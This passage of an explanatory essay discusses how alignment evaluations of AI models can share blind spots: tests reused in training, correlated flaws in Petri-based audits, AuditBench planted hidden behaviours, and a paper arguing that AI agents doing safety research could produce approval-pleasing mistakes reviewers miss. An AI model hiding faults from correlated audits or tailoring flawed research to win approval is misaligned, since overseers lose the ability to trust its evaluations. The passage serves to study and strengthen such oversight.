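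A developer who holds a test back gives up information that could make the model better. The test also can't stay separate from development forever. If it reveals a serious fault, the developer will fix the fault and run the test again, and after several rounds the process will be selecting for models that pass that test, as it does with any other. Using the test for a single decision to release or delay weakens it much less than using it to choose among hundreds of checkpoints. A sensible compromise is to train on some tests, save others for the final decision, and replace those once they have influenced training.

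### Ten tests with the same flaw

Even tests that have never influenced training can all miss the same fault. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a fault, and each of ten tests would miss the fault 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, ten clean results lower the chance of a fault to less than one in a million. But suppose the tests share a flaw, such as the same unrealistic tools, that has a 20% chance of hiding the fault from all of them. When the flaw doesn't hide the fault, each test independently misses it one time in eight, so each test's total miss rate is still 30%. One clean result then lowers the chance of a fault to 3.2%, and all ten lower it only to 2.2%.

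Petri could introduce a shared flaw of this kind. Anthropic uses it to assess every new Claude model, and the UK case study, the saboteur audit and the separate check on the automated researchers were also based on it. In the UK study and the check on the automated researchers, the auditor was a Claude model. If Claude rarely generates a certain kind of scenario, both could miss the same behaviour. For the results in Petri 2.0, Anthropic used auditors from two companies and judges from three. This should help, although models from different companies are trained on much of the same text.

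*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies this reasoning to a plan in which AI agents do most of the research on whether the next model is safe. The paper argues that the plan could produce false confidence even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. Much of the research depends on judgements that people can't check reliably, such as how far an experiment on one model applies to another. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers overlook. The agents also share weights and training data, so ten of their papers may contain the same mistake, in which case anyone who treats the papers as independent evidence will be far too confident. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, but here they could go unnoticed until a dangerous model is released.

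Some readers disagreed about the likely result. One expected people to trust AI-written research less because they would know that some of it was wrong. Millions of AI-written papers might then persuade them no more than thousands of human ones would, and the main harm would be slow progress. This is plausible, but evaluators would have to discount the number of results as well as the quality of each one. In the example above, a cautious evaluator might double each test's miss rate to 60%. If the evaluator still treated the ten tests as independent, they would calculate a 0.07% chance of a fault, when the real chance is 2.2%.

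An engineer who tests physical AI systems replied that part of the problem is easier than the paper suggests. Engineers can measure whether a system behaved acceptably across a list of situations, and they have established ways to check their tests and look for missing situations. The engineer conceded that these methods don't solve how to combine correlated evidence. Chen and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by automating only work that a benchmark can score. People still have to choose the benchmarks, and the team lists unknown and rare failures among the problems its method can't yet address.

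Another reader compared the danger to the models that banks used to price mortgage investments before 2008. The modelers had estimated how often borrowers would default together using data from years in which house prices only rose. More careful statistical analysis of the same data would not have revealed the mistake. The reader proposed bringing in people from other fields who might question the assumptions.

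Developers can partly measure how much two methods' blind spots overlap by planting faults as positive controls and checking whether both methods miss the same ones. In AuditBench, the agent with ordinary chat found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When the agent also had Petri's summaries, the figures were 37 and 41. The two approaches have different weaknesses, so a clean result from each is stronger evidence than two clean results from ordinary chat alone. This comparison covers only faults that someone thought to plant, so it would not reveal a blind spot that the auditors share with the people who plant the faults.
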